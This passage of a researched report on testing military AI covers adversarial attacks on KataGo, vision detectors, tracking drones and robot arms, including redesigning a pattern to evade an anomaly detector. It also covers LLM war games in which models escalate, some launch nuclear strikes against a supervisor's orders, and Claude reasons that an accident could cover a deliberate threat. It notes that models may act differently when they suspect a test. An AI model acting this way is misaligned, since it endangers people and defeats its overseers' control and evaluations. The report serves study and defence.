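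KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary could not win one game in 50 against a new network, even when the network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that network. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47 per cent of 400 games in which the network used 4,096 visits.

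Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They examined later KataGo networks that had trained on many more ring positions. They also ran nine rounds of training an adversary and then retraining KataGo to beat it. Finally, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network design caused the vulnerability.

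| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Games won by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" of two stones, no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
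| Same program | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Same program | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defended programs lost to new adversaries, but the defences made attacks require more resources. More look-ahead also helped. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, the ring attack beat the December 2023 network in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536.

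In the nine-round experiment, KataGo quickly learned to beat each fixed adversary more than 95 per cent of the time, but then lost to the next one. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. Such a collection would be hard to produce, because finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

Later work on other learned controllers supports the same conclusion. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended control programs against 432 trained attackers and identified the most damaging 5 per cent for each program. The six groups had few attackers in common, so a defence can look strong merely because it was tested against attackers tuned to another system. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), retraining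 helped against known attackers, but the protection collapsed once the attackers retrained and their number changed.

### How an altered object misleads a detector

An image classifier turns pixel values into a score for each label. Suppose the score for "tank" is a weighted sum of 100,000 pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.01 will typically change the score by about 0.003, because most of the changes cancel out. If an attacker instead chooses the direction for each pixel to lower the score, changes of the same size lower it by 1, about 300 times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly like this for small changes. A detector can therefore pass a test on thousands of images with random noise and still fail on one that an attacker has altered in this way.

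An enemy usually has to change the scene in front of the other side's camera, for example with a printed pattern, because it rarely controls the camera's pixels. A pattern that covers only part of an object needs strong contrast to make up for its size. It must also still work when seen through a camera, even though distance blurs fine detail, slanting views distort shapes, and colours shift with the weather and the time of day. *VFACamou* (2026), which describes patterned clothing designed against drone cameras, treats all of these as obstacles, along with the risk that a garish pattern will attract a human observer's attention.

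Attacks that succeed on digital images can be much less effective in the physical world. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that many attacks meant to hide objects are impractical in military operations. In one experiment, they drove a Jeep through scrub and desert while a drone filmed it from as high as 400 feet (about 120 metres). Patterns inserted digitally into the images cut detection to nearly zero in all three detectors tested. Printed patterns disrupted detection from low altitude, but not above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve them.

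Zhang and colleagues add that even a pattern that works in 99 per cent of video frames would let the detector find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. That figure is an average at 30 frames a second, and it is probably too optimistic for the defender. Consecutive frames share the same angle, distance and light, so the pattern's failures are likely to come in long runs, with longer gaps between them. Memory across frames does seem to help the defender, though. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial driving systems. Some succeeded every time against particular functions, but overall success was much lower than the academic results had suggested. One likely reason is that many of these systems remember where they have recognised a sign, so a single clear view can be enough.

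Research on vehicle camouflage has progressed but still has gaps. The simulated tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) covered views from all around a vehicle and up to 60 degrees above it. Parts without camouflage, such as tyres, still gave detectors strong cues. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports camouflage that works against unfamiliar detectors and in the physical world, but the method does not model the vehicle's three-dimensional shape, materials or changes of viewpoint. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) uses colours and shapes closer to real military patterns but explicitly does not claim physical stealth.

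### Attacks on drones and robot arms

The 100-foot limit matters less for a drone that flies at its target, because it gets close to whatever the target is wearing or carrying. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, exploited this with a printed umbrella. A tracking drone draws a box around the person it follows and adjusts its distance to keep the box the same size. The umbrella's pattern makes the tracking software lock onto a small patch of fabric, so the box shrinks. The drone then comes closer, as it would if the person were moving away.

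When Xie and colleagues had full knowledge of the tracking model, a pattern designed to keep working at short range brought the drone to within half a metre in every trial, on both models tried, while simpler patterns never did. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone by hand, moving forward until the tracker's box around the target regained its original size, so these trials tested the tracking software without the complications of flight. The researchers also tried the attack on three consumer drones whose software they could not inspect, and the demonstrations ended with the drones captured or crashed.

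They then tested the umbrella against software that looks for inconsistencies in tracking. One such detector, PercepGuard, raised an alarm in 60.7 per cent of cases. After the researchers redesigned the pattern to evade the detector, the figure fell to 2.8 per cent, and the umbrella lost little of its effect on the drone. The alarm rate of another detector, VOGUES, fell from 88.8 to 52.4 per cent. An ordinary umbrella set off VOGUES 66.3 per cent of the time, so an operator would soon have reason to ignore its alarms.

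An attacker can also interfere with the camera's mount. In *Banshee* (2026), researchers used sound to disturb the gimbal that steadies a drone's camera, and the tracker switched to another target in an average of 79.1 per cent of physical trials. The attack succeeded 60 per cent of the time against the built-in tracking of an industrial drone in flight, though the researchers had no knowledge of its software. If an armed drone's tracker switched targets, the drone could strike the wrong one, which may be worse than missing.

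Many recent experiments concern vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), an 18-centimetre printed square cut a real robot arm's success rate from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another. In simulation, simple filters barely reduced the attack's success rate, which was 81.0 per cent with no defence, 79.2 per cent after image compression and 80.2 per cent after blurring.

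Failure rates under attack can only be interpreted alongside the failure rate without an attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports failure in 100 per cent of simulated tasks under attack, but the same models failed 23.5 per cent of the time with no patch in view and 39.5 per cent with an ordinary patch, so the optimised pattern accounts for about 60 percentage points. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an adversarial object lowered success by 14.3 to 18.6 per cent when it was in view of one camera and by 31.2 to 39.9 per cent when it was in view of three. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes patches that made a real robot fail every attempt, although the attackers had no access to its model. There were few trials, and the robot's mechanics can smooth out some wrong commands.

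Better defences use information that the attacker cannot easily alter. A printed pattern changes the camera image but not the readings from the sensors in the robot's joints, and *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a defence that compares the two. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the attacks this defence has to withstand, which requires no knowledge of the target model's design. The 2025 paper also proposes its own defence, which reduced the damage.

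### What adversarial training and certificates guarantee

In adversarial training, developers attack their own system while it learns and train it to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, they look for the network settings θ that minimise

average over examples (*x*, *y*) of the maximum over δ in *S* of *L*(θ; *x* + δ, *y*)

where *x* is an input, *y* is the right answer, *L* measures the error, and *S* is the set of changes δ that an attacker may make. If developers could find the true maximum every time and drive it to a low value, the network would resist every change in *S*, at least on the training examples. For large networks they can't compute that maximum, so they settle for the worst change that some particular attack finds. The result is good evidence of resistance to similar attacks and no guarantee against others.

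In a radar experiment by Zhang and colleagues, simulated metal reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detector's accuracy score from 57 to 32 per cent, and retraining on images with reflectors restored it to 56. The reflectors stayed in place, so the experiment did not test whether retraining would work against an adversary who moved them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors. Training on its more varied collection of patches improved existing defences by 15.09 per cent on a standard accuracy measure, but attacks redesigned for a particular defence could still substantially bypass it.

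Certified robustness methods prove that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, can alter the system's output, so they cover attacks that a search might miss. One method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and each noisy copy receives the leading label with probability at least *p*, no change smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In practice *p* is estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

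With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the certified size is 0.58. Turning a single pixel of a greyscale image from black to white is a change of size 1, so this certificate doesn't cover it, or larger changes such as a net over a tank. Other certificates cover any change inside a patch of limited area, which fits a printed pattern better but still excludes smoke or a new viewing angle.

A certificate also shows only that changes up to a certain size will not alter the label, so a classifier that mistakes a tractor for a tank can have a valid certificate for "tank". If an attacker has already made a larger change, the system may compute a new certificate for the altered image and its wrong label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification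 schemes.

The US defence research agency DARPA (2019) set up its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to develop broader defences, because existing ones dealt with specific attacks defined in advance. GARD's best-known public results are tools such as Armory, a testbed that runs known attacks against defences, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that GARD took over and developed further (DARPA, 2021). DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that by March 2024 the agency had passed defensive technology from GARD to the Pentagon's AI office. Such tools make results easier to repeat and compare. But a system that withstands every attack in the library may still fail against a new one, as KataGo did after it was trained to resist known attacks.

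### How much an enemy would need to know

Many of these attackers had advantages that an enemy might lack, such as a copy of the model or unlimited practice against it. Zhang and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps an attacker, using a small classifier that labelled 73 per cent of everyday images correctly when not under attack.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
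| Everything, including the network's internal numbers | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who knew neither the data nor the design could build a substitute network, design attacks that worked on it, and do nearly as much damage to the real one. But the network was small, and the attacks changed pixels digitally. Xie and colleagues found much weaker transfer between tracking models. On their 100-point measure, the short-range umbrella pattern averaged 53.6 against the model it was made for and 4.0 against others. A plainer pattern, one version of which resembled a standing person, scored 33.9 and 13.1 respectively. An enemy without inside knowledge may therefore have to use a cruder attack.

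An enemy can also obtain this knowledge by getting hold of a drone. Xie and colleagues assume that an attacker buys one of the same type and reverse-engineers it. In war, the enemy may instead recover drones that crash or fail to explode. If it gets the software running, it can test the network as often as Wang and colleagues tested KataGo, and whatever it finds will apply to every drone with the same network. One countermeasure is to keep spare networks and switch after a theft. Zhang and colleagues did this by dividing the training data among three networks, but each was weaker. Their accuracy under attack was only 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a single network trained on all the data and subjected to the same attack.

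Zhang and colleagues also argue that an enemy often has cheaper and better options than a computed pattern. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that an attacker who already has access to the network will often find it more practical to break into the software around a model than to fool the model mathematically. This is a good reason to doubt that enemies would use the more elaborate laboratory attacks, but it does little to show that the systems under attack can be trusted. A weapon that a tarpaulin can defeat is no safer to field than one that only a computed pattern can defeat, and US Marines have evaded a detector without any machine learning. The RAND study dealt only with hiding and left decoys that create false targets for later work, although false targets may be the more serious problem for a weapon that engages by itself.

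DARPA's programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) could show how much the laboratory advantages matter. The *SABER* page states that attacks of this kind "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced a 24-month effort to build a red team and have it attack autonomous vehicles under realistic conditions. Ground vehicles come first, then drones, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*.

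DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a red team that will work at four levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. The team may attack sensors, data and surrounding software as well as the model, and it must account for several sensors at once. Its score depends on how far it degrades both the machine and the decisions of the person supervising it. SABER covers finding vulnerabilities but not developing defences.

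In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract under DARPA's SABER program. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract for physical attacks and field tests. DARPA has not published any success rates, and outside assessors may never see them because every SABER publication needs the agency's approval.

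## Language models in simulated crises and war games

Researchers mostly use war games with language models to learn what a model recommends when nobody is tampering with it, whereas in the laboratory attacks they searched for inputs that would make a system fail. They cast the model as a national leader or an adviser, give it a written scenario, and usually offer a list of actions from negotiation to nuclear attack. In longer games, they add the consequences of each choice to the next prompt and ask again. By 2023, the US military was testing language models on a simulated conflict. Such a model would probably advise a commander, although agentic systems in command and control could carry out its choices directly.

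### From the games of 2024 to those of 2026

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which one language model controlled all eight fictional nations for 14 turns. Each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27. A separate language model described the consequences. The researchers told the nations' models in the prompts that their actions would have real consequences. They ran 150 simulations, ten for each combination of five models and three starting scenarios.

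The researchers gave each action a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed significant de-escalation over the 14 turns. In the scenario with no initial attack, GPT-3.5's average score per nation rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In some runs, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers could find no predictable pattern in these jumps. Nuclear strikes made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario, compared with 7.08 per cent for a version of GPT-4 that lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

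A higher score does not always mean more violence, because many mild actions can outweigh a few violent ones. In the same scenario, the ordinary GPT-4 averaged 9.78 and Llama 2 averaged 4.44, although only Llama 2 used violence. GPT-4 scored higher largely because it took 36.5 non-violent escalatory actions per simulation, compared with 7 for Llama 2. GPT-4 also launched no nuclear strike in any of its 30 simulations. By the calculation used earlier for drone tests, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that it would launch one in fewer than about one simulation in ten.

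These models are now several generations old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study that found similar results in 12 later models, even those with stronger reasoning. Some of the 12 launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. Payne ranked the actions on a numbered ladder from surrender to all-out nuclear war, at 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, at 450 on the ladder, in 95 per cent of the games.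 A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once.

The largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), uses single questions instead of a long game. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the framing to make 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to eight models five times. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No published war game appears to have tested the models of late 2026, so it is not yet known whether these results still hold for them.

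### Variation, wording and tendency

People who call these models unpredictable may mean that the same prompt produces different answers, that a small change of wording changes the answer, or that the models tend to choose force. These are separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) measured how much models' answers vary between runs when the models write freely instead of choosing from a list of options. They asked five models to advise a president on a crisis over Taiwan, collected 20 written answers per simulation, and used a program to score the difference in meaning between every pair. Replacing words with synonyms gives a score of about 0.08 and changing a text's meaning gives about 0.37, so they treated 0.25 or more as a real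 difference. All five models scored well above what rephrasing alone would produce.

Two answers can get a high score even when a president could follow most of the advice in both. In one GPT-4 pair that scored 0.73, one answer proposed holding talks through the United Nations and withdrawing a damaged destroyer. The other proposed a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline and money for automated defences.

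Jensen and colleagues gave the models fixed options, which makes disagreement between runs easier to judge. On questions about escalation, all five runs agreed for only 43 per cent of prompts, and the figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time, so a little of this variation may come from the order of the options. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five in answer to a particular prompt, a tester who asks once will miss it 80 per cent of the time, and one who asks five times will still miss it 33 per cent of the time.

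Shrivastava and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness and asked the same question in 20 different wordings. The answers varied about as much as when they repeated an identical prompt with a little randomness. They varied much less than when the prompt was repeated at the default randomness setting, although the paper's abstract gives a different impression. Changing the crisis, the adviser's role or the country had a larger effect than rewording, as it probably should.

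It is reasonable for a model's advice to depend somewhat on the prompt. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to the prompt saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the share of nuclear threats and strikes by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. The choice of country had a larger effect. The share averaged 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States, which may partly reflect the countries' real doctrines.

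A change in a model's recommendations is harder to justify when only the language has changed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same crisis with the same earlier moves and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

An armed force can reduce these effects by using standard forms and a fixed language, or by asking the model the same question several times and showing the officer how far the answers differ. But it doesn't write the whole prompt, which would also include intercepted messages, field reports and the opponent's public statements. An opponent who knows that talk of national survival shifts the model's advice can put such talk in its messages and statements.

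Neither remedy removes a steady tendency towards force, and a model that gives the same dangerous advice every time passes a consistency test. Gemini was the most consistent model in Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions. It recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it also recommended not escalating most often. For DeepSeek, 78 per cent of the nuclear answers came from prompts where its answers varied between runs, so comparing several answers would flag most of them.

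Payne's results for GPT-5.2 show a tendency that depends on a condition.

| GPT-5.2 in Payne's games | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of highest level reached (maximum 1,000) | 175 | 900 |
| Games with tactical nuclear use by GPT-5.2 | 17% | 100% |
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Tests without deadlines would have made GPT-5.2 appear restrained. A user could predict roughly when it will escalate from this table, although twelve games against other models is a small sample and the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines. The opposing models also overlooked the effect of deadlines. In one game, Gemini noted before the final turn that GPT-5.2 often failed to act on its threats and forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which shows that a forecaster can be right on most turns and still miss the one that decides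 the game.

### Comparing models with experts

Judging whether a model escalates too readily requires knowing what people would do in its place. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a crisis between the United States and China. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams in 80 games per set-up. In the first move, the players recommended a response and rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, they had to respond after learning that the weapon had misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia.

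The researchers found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the experts in how often they chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the researchers could have missed moderate differences. The count also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, yet it was more likely than the newer models to fire on Chinese vessels.

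Of the human expert teams that started with de-escalation, 65 per cent turned aggressive after the misfire, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The difference between the experts and GPT-4 is within the margin of error. The weapon's stated accuracy made no significant difference to the recommendations of the experts or any of the models, which suggests that better test results may not lead to better rules for use.

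People also disagree with one another, so variation alone is a weak criticism of a model. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, and a panel of experts might well split on many of their scenarios. Human disagreement is useful, though, because members of a staff can challenge each other. Lamparth and colleagues found that the simulated players rarely argued and mostly stated short, agreeable opinions. Describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the team did. A commander who asks a model to play five advisers may therefore get only one point of view.

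### When an opponent misreads a machine

*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Horowitz and Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how a machine can worsen a crisis even if it has no tendency to escalate. Human troops can follow a broad order to hold disputed territory without starting a war, and can ignore an instruction that has stopped making sense. An autonomous vessel or drone follows its programming, and its commanders cannot foresee every encounter, so it may do something they would never have ordered, even without malfunctioning. In a tense region, leaders who deploy such systems commit themselves in advance to actions they may not want.

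The opponent sees only the action. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* points out that the opponent may not know whether anyone intended it, and may assume hostile intent to be safe. The danger then depends on how the opponent explains the action and how much that explanation affects its response.

Some evidence suggests that escalation depends more on the damage an incident causes than on the explanation for it. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) reports on a workshop in which policy experts ranked responses to a hypothetical AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region. Kunertova concludes that the target, the physical damage and the casualties drive escalation, whether or not the weapon uses AI. If so, a drone that strays over a border and crashes in a field is unlikely to start a war, whatever the neighbouring state thinks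 its purpose was. But governments in a real crisis may react differently from experts discussing a hypothetical one. Kunertova also warns that enemy interference is hard to tell from system failure, so the drone's owner may blame the opponent for a software fault.

A rival is more likely to mistake an accidental strike for a deliberate one when it does not know how often the other side's weapons fail. Suppose that in a tense week there is a 2 per cent chance that a state orders a strike on a rival's patrol boat, and a 2 per cent chance that one of its drones strikes the boat by mistake. A strike is then equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. If the state deploys more drones and the chance of a mistake rises to 6 per cent, only one strike in four is deliberate. A rival who knew these figures would have more reason to wait for an explanation, although strikes would be twice as common.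 A rival who has never seen such a drone fail has no such reason to wait, and states seldom publish how often their weapons fail. Even a one-in-four chance that the attack was deliberate might be enough for a government to put its forces on alert.

These war games do not show how a rival would interpret an accident involving a machine. In Payne's games, nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that moved them one to three steps up the escalation ladder, and accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe action it had chosen. The rules never let the rival learn that an escalation was accidental, so the game assumes that rivals misread accidents as deliberate instead of testing whether they do. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, the players' own side misfired and the researchers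 scripted China's reaction. A better test would give teams the same incident and vary whether they know that a machine was involved and whether the other side apologises.

Payne's transcripts suggest a reason to doubt apologies for accidents. In several games, Claude reasoned in writing that its own accident could serve as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, because the rival might see both as parts of one plan. If governments come to expect this, they will be less likely to believe a truthful claim that a machine made a mistake.

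### Artificial crises and missing stakes

The rules of a game can encourage players to escalate. In Payne's games, the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, but a player who wanted to win had little reason to concede. The prompts also described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some told the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again. The rules can't fully explain the escalation, though, because GPT-5.2 stayed restrained and lost under the same rules when it had no deadline.

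Lists of options can also distort models' answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and 39 per cent of the others. Many of the alternatives the models proposed combined listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and in practice a condition may be the most important part of the advice. Only one of the 40 alternatives included a nuclear element.

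The lack of real stakes weakens war games with human players more than those with language models. Human players know that nobody will die, while leaders in a real crisis are afraid, and Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. A language model has nothing more at stake in a real war than in a game. Its advice may still change because the prompt contains real reports instead of an invented scenario, and researchers can study that difference. The officer who receives the advice does have something at stake, and only experiments with operators can show how far the officer would resist it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that psychology and organisational behaviour will affect nuclear risk more than the technology itself.

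### Models that suspect a test

A language model may also infer that it is being tested. If it then recommends something it would not recommend in actual use, the game's result will mislead people who rely on it.

A model that classifies a scenario as a possible test does not necessarily behave differently as a result. If researchers find that a model often does this in tests, they also need to know how often it does so during ordinary work. If the two rates are similar, its behaviour in tests could still be a fair guide to its behaviour in use.

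Most of the war games of 2024 to 2026 were easily recognizable as games. Payne's models played "State Alpha" and "State Beta". *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* presented the crisis as an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike. These refusals show that the same models can respond differently to a game and to a direct question.

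A model that recognizes a war game as artificial could bias the results in either direction. It may recommend more restraint than it would in use if it suspects a safety test, or play to win if it takes the crisis for a game. When Lamparth and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more emphatically that the players were only role-playing, the results did not change. Those models are too old for this to be strong evidence about current ones, but the experiment would be easy to repeat. Researchers could compare an announced game, a scenario presented as real, and the same facts spread across a day of routine staff documents. If all three produced the same advice, recognition would matter less. If the advice differed, researchers would still not know which version came closest to a real crisis, because a model told that a crisis is real may not treat it as real.

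*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, distinguishes audits before deployment from monitoring during operation and the investigation of incidents afterwards. An armed force that monitors its advisory models could use the records to check whether their recommendations in daily work match those they gave in games. It could do this for routine decisions but hardly for nuclear crises, which are rare. Such crises also look much like the scenarios that researchers write, so a model that often identifies scenarios as likely tests may do the same in a real crisis and give a government the advice it would give in a game.

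## Trials on test ranges and in flight

War games can test what a language model writes in a crisis, but a drone, boat or jet also depends on its sensors, radio links and engines. Developers can test the whole machine on a range, in the air or at sea. These trials use the real machine in real weather, but people from its own side play the enemy.

### From simulation to operational testing

Developers usually start in simulation. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) explains that this is standard for air combat because the software needs a great deal of practice data, and data from real aircraft are scarce, expensive to collect and often classified. How much of the training carries over to flight depends on how faithfully the simulation reproduces the real aircraft and its equipment.

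Testers then replace the simulated parts with real ones. In software-in-the-loop testing, the code intended for the real vehicle controls a simulated one. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the code runs on the actual onboard computer, which receives simulated signals. In developmental testing, engineers and test crews use the real vehicle to look for faults and check the design against its specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange.

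| Stage | What is real | Example of a fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and software-in-the-loop | The control software | A drone circles until its fuel runs out because its reward for patience is too high |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and the onboard computer | The computer takes too long to process each picture |
| Developmental testing | The whole machine, in expert hands | Vibration blurs the camera |
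| Operational testing | The whole machine, in ordinary hands | Tired troops enter the wrong target area |

These added sources of trouble help explain why the National Research Council found lower reliability in operational tests than in late developmental ones. More realistic trials also cost more money, so the number of trials falls steeply from the top of the table to the bottom.

### Air combat with the X-62A

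The best-known flight trials of a learned system in air combat used the X-62A, or VISTA, a two-seat F-16 fighter modified so that experimental software can fly it. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) chose dogfighting, or close-range combat, as its test problem. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), AI agents first flew the aircraft in early December 2022, less than three years after they began flying simulated F-16s.

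The agents taught themselves to dogfight in "billions" of simulations (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*), where they consistently beat human pilots. But the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so an agent could win with a turn that would break a real F-16, and its score would not reflect the problem. The team added structural limits before the live dogfights.

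DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and then nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine, however, reports that all 21 flights came before the dogfights, so it is unclear how many flights the dogfights took.

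Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). This is good evidence that the agents could fly close to another jet, in the set-ups tried, without alarming an experienced pilot. The aircraft also has a safety trip system, and an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said it let the team change an agent and fly it again within hours. A full safety record would have to count any trips of this system as well as the pilots' interventions.

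The main purpose of the ACE flights was safety. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran ACE, said in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) that they were meant to establish a way to show that such agents can be tested safely. Testers checked whether the AI stayed within the aircraft's limits, avoided collisions, and followed training rules such as having a clear line of fire. Colonel James Valpiani of the Test Pilot School said that some of the AI's behaviour differed from what the team expected, and Hefron said that gaps remained between simulation and flight.

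Officials refused to give the win-loss record, citing national security, but Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023, after a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed air combat, that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that the X-62A's agent received its opponent's data directly and did not have to find the opponent with sensors. Those data might include fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data every second, some of it wrong. An enemy will not transmit its position, so even a published win rate would be weak evidence of how the AI would perform in a fight where it has to find the other aircraft itself.

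Search, an Air Force test pilot, says the X-62A tests also left out contested environments, non-cooperative adversaries and missions other than air-to-air combat. ACE cost tens of millions of dollars and required hundreds of specialists. Search was presenting a cheaper training tool and had a reason to stress these gaps, but they fit what the programme's officials said about its aims.

The software changes also make the record harder to interpret. They came to more than 100,000 lines over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Valpiani told Defense One that engineers loaded changes while the jet waited to take off and switched between versions of an agent in the air. This is a good way to find and fix faults, but the system kept changing, so the flights tested a series of different systems. Even if one unchanged version had flown all 21 flights without a failure, its failure rate could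 still be as high as 13 per cent, counting each flight as one trial.

### Live sensors and simulated enemies

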